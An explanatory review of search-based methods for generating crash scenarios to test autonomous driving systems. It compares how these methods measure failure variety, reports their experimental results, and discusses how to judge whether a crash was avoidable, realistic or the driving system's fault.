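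The number of crashes is a misleading measure of how many kinds of failure a search finds, because an evolutionary search tends to repeat crashes it has already found. Suppose one search finds 300 crashes that all come from a failure to detect slow merging cars, and another finds 12 crashes from six different faults. The second search is more useful because it gives the engineer six faults to repair instead of one.

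### Counting distinct failures

Ideally, testers would count faults, treating two crashes as the same fault if one repair would prevent both. That requires diagnosing every crash and often repairing the software, so researchers use substitutes. The simplest is to sort crashes by hand, as Tang and colleagues did, but the result depends on the sorters' judgment.

Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, give each scenario a fingerprint that lists the position and speed of two background vehicles in each of six steps. This makes 12 position-speed pairs, with speeds rounded down to the nearest 10 miles per hour. The difference between two scenarios is their Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of pairs they share divided by the number of distinct pairs across both lists. If two scenarios share six pairs, the distance is 1 − 6/18, or about 0.67.

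Ghazal and colleagues call each distinct fingerprint among the crashes a "failure cluster", although they do no clustering. If one vehicle goes 31 miles per hour instead of 29 in a single step, an otherwise identical crash counts as a new cluster.

A feature map groups similar failures. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) used one to compare programs that generate difficult roads. It described each failure by four features: how many directions the road covered, its sharpest curve, how much the steering varied, and how close the car drove to the edge of the lane. Dividing each feature into ten intervals gives 10,000 cells, and a program's score depends on how many cells contain at least one of its failures.

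Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, want testing to find failures across the whole failing region, meaning all the scenarios in which the system fails. Measuring this coverage requires knowing where the region is. With real driving software, testers can only estimate that, for example by simulating a grid of scenarios.

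All these measures except the count of faults describe how scenarios or crashes differ. A single fault that causes crashes at many speeds can fill many cells, and two unrelated faults can fall into the same cell.

### Evolution aimed at variety

MAP-Elites is an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the most dangerous scenario found so far in each cell of a feature map. In every round, it picks an occupied cell at random, mutates the scenario there, simulates the result, and works out which cell the new scenario belongs in. If that cell is empty, it keeps the new scenario. Otherwise, it compares the new scenario only with the one already in that cell and keeps the more dangerous of the two.

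In the earlier cut-in example, scenario E ended in a crash with a speed difference of 8 meters per second. Scenario D, with a difference of 2 meters per second and a late cut-in, left 14.5 meters to spare. An ordinary search would soon drop D in favor of E's descendants. If the map's features are speed difference and start time, the map keeps D as the best scenario in its cell. A mutation that shortens D's starting gap from 25 meters to 10 then produces a crash in which the other car cuts in two meters ahead at nearly the same speed.

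Biagiola and colleagues took the idea of feature maps from Zohdinasab and colleagues, who had used this kind of search, or illumination search, to test driving systems. The main drawback of illumination search is how long it takes. At 3.6 minutes per simulation, as in the original AV-Fuzzer experiments, trying just one scenario for each of 10,000 cells would take 25 days. The search also looks for variety only in the features the tester chose.

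### Does Pareto selection miss most failures?

Many evolutionary searches optimize for several goals at once using Pareto selection, which favors scenarios that no other scenario beats on every goal. Sorokin and colleagues argue that these searches poorly cover the range of scenarios in which the car fails.

In the cut-in example, the goals might be a small distance and a large difference in speed. If the other car cuts in 15 meters ahead at a difference of 8 meters per second, the ego vehicle is one meter short of the space it needs to avoid a crash. If the other car cuts in 5 meters ahead at a difference of 12 meters per second, the ego vehicle is 25 meters short. The second crash is more extreme on both goals, so the search ranks it higher and tends to drop the first, even though the first may come from a different fault. With two goals, the unbeaten scenarios usually form a curve, but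 the failing region of a scenario with three variables is a volume, so a search that converges on the curve leaves most of that region unexplored.

Testers can reduce the problem by keeping every failure the search finds along the way, or by making variety one of the search's goals, as MOSAT and EVITA do. Tang and colleagues object that a variety goal helps only within the family of scenarios the tester has defined. A search that varies the parameters of a cut-in will find many different cut-ins but no left turns.

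*Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (2024) combines Pareto selection with a classifier. After a round of evolution, the method trains the classifier to separate failing scenarios from passing ones, then uses it to draw 30 more random samples before evolution resumes. The test case was an automated parking system.

Pareto selection works well for finding the unbeaten scenarios. *TESTNAV* (2026) uses it to find input changes that are as small as possible but reduce a system's performance as much as possible. When there were many such trade-offs, it scored 0.704 for recovering them, compared with 0.557 for greedy search and 0.510 for random search. This is consistent with Sorokin and colleagues' complaint, which is about failures away from the best trade-offs.

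### Particles that repel each other

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Particles to Perils* that evolutionary algorithms settle too early on a few kinds of failure in dense traffic. In one simulated town with 372 starting points, the ego vehicle and five others can start in about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ arrangements, and the dangerous arrangements lie in separate regions.

Their alternative, published in July 2026, uses Stein variational gradient descent, which moves a set of points, or particles, toward high values of a function while keeping them apart. Each particle is the starting position and heading of one road user relative to the ego vehicle. A small model, trained on earlier simulations, predicts how dangerous each start is. At every step, particle i moves in the direction

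φ(xᵢ) = (1/N) × Σ [k(xⱼ, xᵢ) × τ∇h(xⱼ) + β∇k(xⱼ, xᵢ)]

summed over all N particles. Here h is the predicted danger, ∇ gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest, and k is close to 1 for neighboring particles and close to 0 for distant ones. The first term moves the particle toward greater danger and the second pushes it away from its neighbors, with τ and β setting the strengths. Without the second term, every road user might end up directly in front of the ego vehicle.

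This repulsion acts between road users in the same scenario, so it does not directly make one scenario different from the next. A separate step varies the scenarios by generating random candidates and choosing the one farthest from all the scenarios already run.

Liang and colleagues tested Apollo 8.0 in the CARLA simulator with 20 other road users. Each method had 400 runs in each of four towns. The 400 runs took about six hours per town, and the team repeated everything four times. A violation could be a collision, crossing a solid line, running a red light, or standing still for more than 15 seconds when the way was clear. The table shows averages over the four towns for four ways of choosing the starting positions. The same program, based on an earlier generator called KING, steered the other road users for all four. Distance measures how much the failing scenarios differed, and map coverage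 is the share of the town's starting points that road users near the ego vehicle occupied in those scenarios.

| Starting positions | Violation rate | Distance | Map coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles and distant candidates | 22.8% | 0.32 | 48.7% |
| Particles and random candidates | 19.7% | 0.30 | 46.5% |
| Evolutionary algorithm | 20.2% | 0.29 | 39.2% |
| Random | 19.9% | 0.29 | 43.0% |

The full method did best on all three measures. The evolutionary algorithm was practically no better than random starts at causing violations, and it covered less of the map. Particles alone did not raise the violation rate either, so the improvement came from combining them with the search for distant candidates.

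The paper's headline improvement of 27.68% is relative and comes from one town, where the rate rose from 18.06% to 23.06%. Most differences were significant in a t-test. The team also used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, but with only four repetitions its p-value cannot fall below 0.125, so it could not have confirmed any of the differences. Map coverage is also a poor measure of faults, because finding the same fault at 50 different junctions would raise it 50 times.

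### Language models that write the scenario

Legend, Tang and colleagues' method, uses a language model to choose the type of scenario and an evolutionary algorithm to set its numerical values. GPT-4 reads an American accident report and lists what each vehicle did and how the vehicles affected each other. A second step turns this list into a template. For example, one car might change lanes and slow down, and another might then move into the ego vehicle's lane. The driving system under test controls the ego vehicle, which replaces the vehicle that contributed least to the accident. The evolutionary algorithm then varies the positions, speeds and timing to find scenarios that are dangerous, interactive and varied.

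The table shows results for 1,400 simulations of Apollo 7.0. The figures are averages over five repetitions, except the crash counts, which the paper gives as single totals.

| Method | Crashes | Types | Simulations to find all its types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legend | 96 | 11 | 1,354 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 297 | 4 | 594 |
| Random sampling | 64 | 2 | 642 |
| Legend with a single language-model step | 28 | 2 | 982 |

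Legend found all four types of failure that AV-Fuzzer found and seven more, and was still finding new ones near the end of its budget. But the team restricted AV-Fuzzer to one type of road with a fixed number of background vehicles, such as a straight road with two. Legend worked from 20 accident reports with different roads and numbers of vehicles, so AV-Fuzzer could not have produced some of the failures Legend found, however well it searched.

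The last row is a fairer comparison, because both versions of Legend used the same reports and the same evolutionary algorithm. When one language-model step wrote the templates directly from the reports, the search found only two types of failure. Tang and colleagues examined nine of the reports where this version had missed a type, and traced most of the misses to maneuvers that were absent from the templates, out of order or given the wrong range of values. So most of the variety in the failures Legend finds seems to come from its templates.

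The paper also divides the number of types by the number of crashes, which gives 11.5% for Legend and 1.3% for AV-Fuzzer. This is unfair to longer searches, because once a search has found all the types it can reach, every further crash lowers the ratio.

### Language models instead of evolution

Teach-to-Crash uses the same grid of nine positions around the ego vehicle as PAFOT, an evolutionary search described earlier, but replaces the evolutionary algorithm with two language models. A small model, the student, writes ten scenarios at a time. If the last ten improve too little in how often or how soon they cause a crash, a stronger model, the teacher, writes a line of advice for the next batch.

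Ghazal and colleagues compared it with PAFOT and with ChatScene, which uses a language model without feedback from the simulations. They ran each method ten times in each of two CARLA setups, with the tested car driving more slowly in the second. They tested CARLA's built-in autopilot, which is much simpler than Apollo.

| Method | Scenarios ending in a crash | Failure clusters per run |
|---|---|---|
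| Teach-to-Crash | 91% and 90% | 405 and 404 |
| PAFOT | 78% and 81% | 236 and 255 |
| ChatScene | 52% and 76% | 199 and 289 |

The cluster counts are much weaker evidence of variety than they appear. Teach-to-Crash caused about 409 crashes per run in the first setup and had 405 clusters, so nearly every crash counted as a different kind of failure. The published rates imply that ChatScene caused about 201 crashes per run, and it had 199 clusters. There are about 10²¹ possible fingerprints, with eight positions and seven speed ranges for each of 12 pairs, so two separately written scenarios will hardly ever match. For both language-model methods, the number of clusters therefore mostly reflects the number of crashes.

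PAFOT's crashes, about 367 in total, fell into only 236 clusters, so some were repeats of the same kind. Its scenarios also differed less, with an average Jaccard distance of 0.34 compared with 0.54 for Teach-to-Crash. The language models therefore wrote more varied scenarios, but nobody has checked whether these exposed more faults in the autopilot. Ghazal and colleagues also do not establish whether the three methods found the same failures.

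The experiment does not show that the teacher helps. In the first setup, scenarios written with its advice made up 78% of all scenarios and 77% of the crashes, so they ended in a crash slightly less often than the student's unaided ones. This comparison is biased against the teacher, which is used only when the search is going badly. A proper test would run the student alone for the whole budget.

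### Evolving scenarios and changes separately

A car that keeps its speed when heavy rain begins may finish a test without crashing but still be driving badly. Metamorphic testing targets such failures by running a scenario twice, with one change, and checking a rule about how the car's behavior should differ. One such rule is that the car should slow down if a pedestrian appears at the roadside.

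Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases*, evolve the scenarios and the changes in two separate populations and test them in combination. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm ties each change to one scenario, so it can lose a useful change that started out with an uneventful scenario. With separate populations, the program can pair that change with a better scenario.

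They tested InterFuser, a neural network that drives from camera and laser data, in CARLA. Each method had 200 simulations and ten repetitions. They counted two violations as distinct only if the scenarios differed by a minimum distance, and repeated the count for different minimum distances and levels of severity. On average across these settings, co-evolution found 83% more distinct violations of the rules about slowing down than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, and 87% more than random sampling.

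At intermediate settings, co-evolution found 3.8 distinct violations per run, the ordinary algorithm 1.8, and random sampling 2.1. The ordinary algorithm did no better than random sampling, perhaps because a population of seven and a limit of 200 simulations gave it little time to evolve. None of the three methods found a violation of another group of rules, which require that fog or rain not change the car's steering.

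Random sampling found the most widely spread violations. It also found more violations than co-evolution when the team counted mild but very different ones. At the lowest severity, the ordinary algorithm found violations of 4.2 different combinations of rules per run, compared with 3.0 for co-evolution and 1.0 for random sampling. A paper could have named any of the three methods as the most varied, depending on which measure it reported.

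### The testing-tool competitions

Researchers who invent a method usually run the experiments that compare it with others. In a tool competition, the organizers run every program on the same task, so the results are more neutral.

The latest competitions concern how to use existing tests rather than how to generate new ones. *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) and *ICST Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Starace and colleagues, 2026) describe competitions for programs that order tests so that failures appear early. The only entrant in the SBFT competition did better than a random order when it worked, but it failed on 35,659 of 41,600 sets of tests. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) compared five programs for selecting tests.

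Three programs competed to generate tests in 2024 (Biagiola and Klikovits, *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*). The 2023 competition had six entrants, each with three hours per run to generate roads on which a car would leave its lane. The organizers kept the final settings secret. The two tested systems were BeamNG.AI, which knows the whole road in advance, and DAVE-2, a neural network that steers from camera images. To compute a program's diversity score, the organizers took the share of known failure cells it filled in an average run on each system and added the two shares. A cell was known if any program filled it in any run.

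| Program | Method | Failures per run, BeamNG.AI | Failures per run, DAVE-2 | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | Systematic combinations of curves and lengths | 43.3 | 6.0 | 0.222 |
| RIGAA | Reinforcement learning and evolution | 30.3 | 4.2 | 0.151 |
| WOGAN | Generative neural network | 22.8 | 0.4 | 0.070 |
| EvoMBT | Model of possible roads | 13.5 | 1.4 | 0.062 |
| RoadSign | Optimization with several goals | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.040 |
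| Spirale | Search | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.006 |

CRAG, which systematically tries combinations of road segments, found more failures, and a wider variety of them, than the program that used evolution. But an average run of CRAG filled only about 11% of the known cells, so it missed most of the variety that the six programs found between them.

The result may not carry over to traffic. The roads were flat and empty, and a few numbers were enough to describe them. Testing combinations systematically gets much harder when several vehicles each choose a maneuver every second.

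### How fair are the comparisons?

Methods that run the same number of simulations do not necessarily take the same amount of time. Legend took 32 seconds per scenario and AV-Fuzzer took 47, so 1,400 simulations took about 12 and a half hours with Legend and about 18 with AV-Fuzzer. The choice of budget can also reverse a ranking. A larger share of Teach-to-Crash's scenarios ended in a crash, but PAFOT caused more crashes per hour of simulated driving (179 compared with 136, averaged over the two setups). Ghazal and colleagues did not measure the time or cost of the language models.

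Comparisons often put the older methods at a disadvantage. Yousefizadeh and colleagues ran a pilot experiment to tune co-evolution, but took the ordinary algorithm's settings from the literature. Liang and colleagues wrote their own versions of MOSAT and of GARL, a method designed to test how drones land. Ghazal and colleagues acknowledge leaving out evolutionary searches designed for variety, such as BehAVExplor and DoFuzz. None of these experiments included MAP-Elites, so they mostly compare new methods with evolutionary searches for danger.

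Results for one driving system may not hold for another. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) repeated an experiment with NSGAII-DT, an earlier evolutionary search, on a different system. The values for the spread of the search results were very different from those in the original study, although the two studies differed too much to compare directly.

Much of this research uses Apollo because it is one of the few complete driving systems that anyone can download. Tang and colleagues ran it in a 2021 version of the LGSVL simulator and gave it the exact positions of other vehicles to avoid delays in the simulated perception. No search in that setup could have found the perception faults that AV-Fuzzer exposed in 2020, such as mistaking two cars side by side for one.

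## Which failures are realistic, avoidable and the driving system's fault?

A search can find many kinds of crash without finding a fault in the driving system. Another car may have rammed the ego vehicle from behind, or cut in so close that no maneuver could have prevented a collision. The crash may also depend on something that never happens on a road, such as a truck stopping instantly from 60 miles per hour.

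*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, a 2025 critique of testing methods by Li and colleagues, collects counts of how often background vehicles cause the crashes. In one experiment, where these vehicles started at random places and drove at constant speeds, they caused all 1,109 crashes. They also caused 151 of 192 crashes in a manual check of AV-Fuzzer's results and 10 of 31 in DriveFuzz's.

Testers ask whether a crash was avoidable, whether the driving system was at fault, and whether the crash could happen in real traffic. The answers can differ for the same crash. Suppose a driver runs a red light 60 meters ahead of the ego vehicle, which is going 15 meters per second and never brakes. The crash is easily avoidable, but the other driver broke the law. If the ego vehicle is following a car at a distance of one meter and that car brakes hard, the ego vehicle can't stop in time, but it is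 at fault for driving so close.

### Avoidable with different settings

In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020) call a crash avoidable if the same driving system, with different settings, gets through the same scenario safely. They tested a path planner from an industrial partner. In *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026) explain that the planner penalizes each possible path for things like harsh acceleration and danger, and that the settings are weights that determine how much each penalty counts.

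Suppose the planner can brake hard, with a penalty of 8 for discomfort and 1 for danger, or brake gently, with penalties of 2 and 3. If danger counts double, the total penalty is 10 for braking hard and 8 for braking gently, so the car brakes gently and crashes. If danger counts four times, the totals are 12 and 14, so the car brakes hard and stops in time, which means the crash was avoidable.

Testers in industry usually search for a crash first and then for settings that prevent it. Calò and colleagues found that the first search may end with crashes so severe that no settings help. In the cut-in example, that might be a car cutting in two meters ahead. They therefore search for the crash and the settings at the same time, which favors a milder cut-in where different settings would prevent the crash. This combined search found more avoidable crashes than the two-step search, including in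 cases where the two-step search found none.

The definition doesn't require an expert to decide what good driving is, and every avoidable crash comes with settings that prevent it. But those settings may cause crashes in other situations. For example, a car that brakes harder may be hit from behind more often.

Tran and colleagues object that changing the weights can't repair flawed planning logic or errors in perception. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian will hit them whatever the planner's weights are, so the crash will count as unavoidable. The definition also works only for planners that have such weights.

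### Avoidable by a careful driver

A tester can instead put a model of a careful human driver in the ego vehicle's place and see whether it crashes too. Tran and colleagues use a model from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association. After noticing a danger, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to apply the brakes. Braking then builds up to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds.

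In one scenario, the ego vehicle is traveling at 20 kilometers per hour when an oncoming car makes a U-turn across its path at 10 kilometers per hour. The careful driver in the model crashes if the turn begins 15 meters away but stops in time if it begins 16 meters away, so a driving system should also stop in time at 16 meters.

Whether a crash is avoidable depends heavily on how early the driver notices the danger. In *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety*, more than 90% of the generated crashes were avoidable if an ideal system acted two seconds before the collision. The careful driver takes 1.15 seconds to start braking, so it has no time to brake if the danger appears one second before the collision.

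### Assigning responsibility by replaying the crash

CARS, the method in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, uses a model of a careful driver to assign responsibility. After a crash, the program replays the attacker's exact path with the model driver in the tested car. The model driver keeps to the car's recorded path and can only brake, after a delay of 0.75 seconds and at up to 6 m/s². If the model driver avoids the crash, CARS attributes the crash to the driving system. The model comes from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which uses a "careful and competent" human driver as the standard for such systems.

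The researchers generated 408 crashes from recorded city scenes, with a neural-network planner driving the tested car. The model driver avoided 362 of them (88.7%), and two other model drivers avoided 79.7% and 97.1%. All three avoided the same 73.8% of the crashes, and all three failed to avoid another 2.2%. For the remaining 24%, whether a crash counted as avoidable depended on which model driver was used.

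By the same test, the driving system was responsible for 44.8% of the crashes from a generator called SafeSim, though there were only 29, and 7.3% of those from STRIVE. Rempe and colleagues had judged 86.8% of STRIVE's crashes avoidable. The two studies tested different driving systems, but much of the gap probably comes from how they defined avoidable. Rempe and colleagues' search allowed steering and used the attacker's future movements, while the model driver could only react and brake.

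The high share for CARS is probably due to how gently its attackers drive. Their strongest acceleration averaged 2.26 m/s², compared with 6.12 m/s² for STRIVE's. The researchers describe responsibility as part of the generation process, but their published training reward for the attacker has no term for it. The attacker is rewarded for getting closer to the tested car and for hitting it, and the program checks responsibility only afterwards.

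The share was lower on other roads, at 76.4% on Chinese highways and 57.5% at a German roundabout. Braking is less useful when vehicles approach from the side, and the model driver can't steer, so the researchers call 88.7% a lower bound on the share of avoidable crashes.

The replay formula weakens that claim because it subtracts the model driver's braking from the tested car's actual speed. If the tested car was already braking at 4 m/s² and the model driver brakes at 6 m/s², the replayed car slows down at 10 m/s², which is beyond the model driver's limit. Some of the 362 crashes may therefore have been unavoidable.

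This kind of responsibility depends on whether a careful driver would have avoided the crash, much more than on who broke the rules. If another car swerves into the ego vehicle's lane and a careful driver would have braked in time, the driving system is responsible.

### Assigning fault by traffic law

*ADVFUZZ* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) assigns fault using two rules from American traffic law. The driver behind is at fault in a rear-end crash, and the driver changing lanes is at fault in a crash during a lane change.

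The program AdvFuzz is designed to provoke crashes that are the ego vehicle's fault. A background vehicle slows down if the ego vehicle is directly behind it, and changes lanes toward the ego vehicle if the two are side by side. If the ego vehicle is ahead in the next lane, the background vehicle speeds up to get in front, which makes it less likely to hit the ego vehicle from behind. An evolutionary algorithm chooses the starting positions and the weather.

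Lu and colleagues tested Apollo 8.0 on a two-lane city road for 12 hours with each method. The table shows averages over three runs. A violation is a crash, crossing a forbidden line, or failing to reach the destination.

| Method | Violations | Caused by Apollo | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFuzz | 540 | 470 | 87% |
| AV-Fuzzer | 260 | 37 | 14% |
| NSGAII-DT | 211 | 13 | 6% |
| AutoFuzz | 163 | 28 | 17% |
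| Random | 92 | 5 | 5% |

AdvFuzz also found ten types of violation caused by Apollo, while no other method found more than six. On a four-lane highway, Apollo caused 233 of AdvFuzz's 340 violations, or 69%.

These shares are not strictly comparable, because a program applied the rules to AdvFuzz's violations, while two of the researchers judged the other methods' violations by hand. The researchers checked 268 of the program's classifications and found that 91.79% were correct. The program was less accurate on violations caused by other vehicles. It attributed about a quarter of them to Apollo, and about a quarter of the violations it attributed to other vehicles were Apollo's fault.

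The rules also ignore whether Apollo could have avoided the crash. Suppose a car cuts in two meters ahead of Apollo while driving 8 meters per second slower. If Apollo hits it before the lane change is complete, the other driver is at fault. If the lane change finishes just before the impact, Apollo is at fault, although it had only a quarter of a second to react. But if a car drifts across for five seconds and Apollo never brakes, the other driver is still at fault as long as the lane change is unfinished at impact.

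AdvFuzz's results depend on how much room the background vehicles leave Apollo. By default, a background vehicle locates the ego vehicle by dividing the lanes beside it into zones 20 meters long. Zones of 40 meters give Apollo more distance to react. With them, the number of violations Apollo caused fell from 470 to 129, although its share of the violations rose slightly to 90%.

### Do simulated crashes resemble real ones?

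Most realism measures compare simulated driving with ordinary human driving. *Synthetic vs. Real* (Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, 2025) instead compared simulated crashes with real crashes of self-driving cars. The 1,049 simulated crashes came from DeepScenario, a public dataset built by searching for scenarios in which Apollo fails. The real ones came from 282 reports that companies filed with the California Department of Motor Vehicles, excluding crashes in which a person was driving.

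Both sources recorded five attributes: weather, lighting, road surface, road conditions and type of crash. The table shows the main differences.

| Share of crashes | California | DeepScenario |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 86.5% | 50.8% |
| Rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| Daylight | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| Wet road | 6.0% | 49.2% |
| Unusual road conditions | 3.2% | 0 |
| Rear-end | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Sideswipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
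| Vehicle and pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |

Many of these differences come from DeepScenario's design. It uses equal amounts of sun and rain, and of day and night, with no other weather or times of day. The crashes also split almost equally, so simulated rain and darkness seem to have made little difference to Apollo. That may be a fault of the simulator, because real rain affects both sensors and tires.

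Song and colleagues also measured how close each simulated crash was to the most similar real one. They turned each crash into a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for every value that applied, such as "rain" or "rear-end". Two crashes that differ in one attribute are √2 (about 1.41) apart. A later step that shortened the lists changed the distances slightly.

After removing duplicates, Song and colleagues had 24 simulated crashes and 40 real ones. Seventeen of the simulated crashes exactly matched a real crash. The distance from a simulated crash to the nearest real one averaged 0.17 and was at most 1.07. The distance from a real crash to the nearest other real crash averaged 0.68 and was at most 1.40. They conclude that the simulated crashes are similar to real ones.

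This comparison favors the simulated crashes because, with duplicates removed, no real crash can exactly match another, but a simulated crash can exactly match a real one. An exact match also means little, because DeepScenario has only 24 combinations of weather (two kinds), lighting (two kinds) and crash type (six), and all of them occurred. The 17 matches show, for example, that a self-driving car has been in a rear-end crash on a rainy night, but not that the vehicles' speeds, distances or maneuvers were realistic.

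Song and colleagues recommend comparing those details in future and simulating a wider range of conditions after checking that the simulator represents them properly. DeepScenario's lead creator told them that its simulator couldn't produce snow or roadworks, and that cars sometimes flew into the air after a collision. Song and colleagues also want companies to report their test conditions. Without that information, nobody can tell whether crashes in rain are rare because the cars handle rain well or because they seldom drive in it.

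When a simulation produces a new type of crash, one suggestion is to check it in road tests and use the results to correct the simulation. The crash records alone can't show that this type never happens on real roads. If it makes up one in a thousand real crashes, there is about a 75% chance that none of the 282 reports includes it.

### Should tests include other drivers' mistakes?

Li and colleagues object to tests that no driving system could pass, and also to tests in which other drivers break the law. If a car on a side road runs a stop sign and causes a crash, they would not count the crash as a failure of the driving system. They think building attackers that create danger but always leave a safe way out is as hard as designing a safe driving system.

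They propose scenarios in which the ego vehicle must give way, for example when merging or crossing at a yield sign. The other vehicles only have to follow the rules, so a crash is the ego vehicle's fault. As in their 2024 study, the tester calculates whether a safe response exists.

They also warn of false acceptance, in which a car passes a test by luck. Suppose the ego vehicle and another car approach a merge at the same speed, and they can collide only if both are within five meters of the merge point at once. If their distances from it differ by more than ten meters, the ego vehicle will pass the test even if it ignores the other car. A useful test is one the ego vehicle would fail if it kept its speed.

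These scenarios are still hard. Li and colleagues tested eight driving systems, including Apollo, Autoware and four neural networks. At intersections with yield signs, seven of the eight failed in 47.5% to 71.5% of cases, typically because they set off without enough time to cross. This fault appeared even when the other drivers followed the rules.

The opposing view is that a driving system should also handle other people's mistakes, because real drivers do run stop signs. A good human driver who has the right of way still brakes for a car that clearly isn't going to stop. Autoware did not slow down for such cars at roundabouts, and a tester who discarded every crash in which another driver failed to yield would have missed that weakness.

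Tran and colleagues' experiments also support this view. In each scenario, an oncoming car either made a U-turn across the ego vehicle's path or swerved into its lane to get around an obstacle. They chose only cases in which the careful driver could avoid a crash by braking. Autoware, a version of Autoware with an added emergency brake, and six neural networks drove these scenarios 426 times in total and crashed 176 times. Under a rule that blames whoever leaves their lane, the driving system would not be at fault for any of the crashes in the swerve scenarios.

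Engineers can use such results. The emergency brake, which stopped the car whenever the time to collision fell below two seconds, prevented all of Autoware's crashes in the U-turn scenarios and all but three in the swerve scenarios. Waymo also tests how its system handles other people's mistakes. *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, describes tests in which another road user starts the conflict and the car has to take urgent evasive action.

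For an engineer, avoidability is a better reason to keep or discard a crash than legal fault. This test discards crashes in which another car runs a stop sign and appears too late for anyone to react, the case where Li and colleagues' objection is strongest. It keeps those in which a careful driver would have seen the other car coming. But a careful driver is a low standard for a machine, because a computer could react sooner. At 20 meters per second, a car travels 23 meters during the careful driver's 1.15-second delay.

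Replaying only the last few seconds can also make a crash look unavoidable when it resulted from bad driving earlier. If the ego vehicle passes a row of parked cars at 15 meters per second and a child runs out ten meters ahead, neither a careful driver nor a computer can stop in time. But a careful driver would have slowed down before reaching the parked cars.
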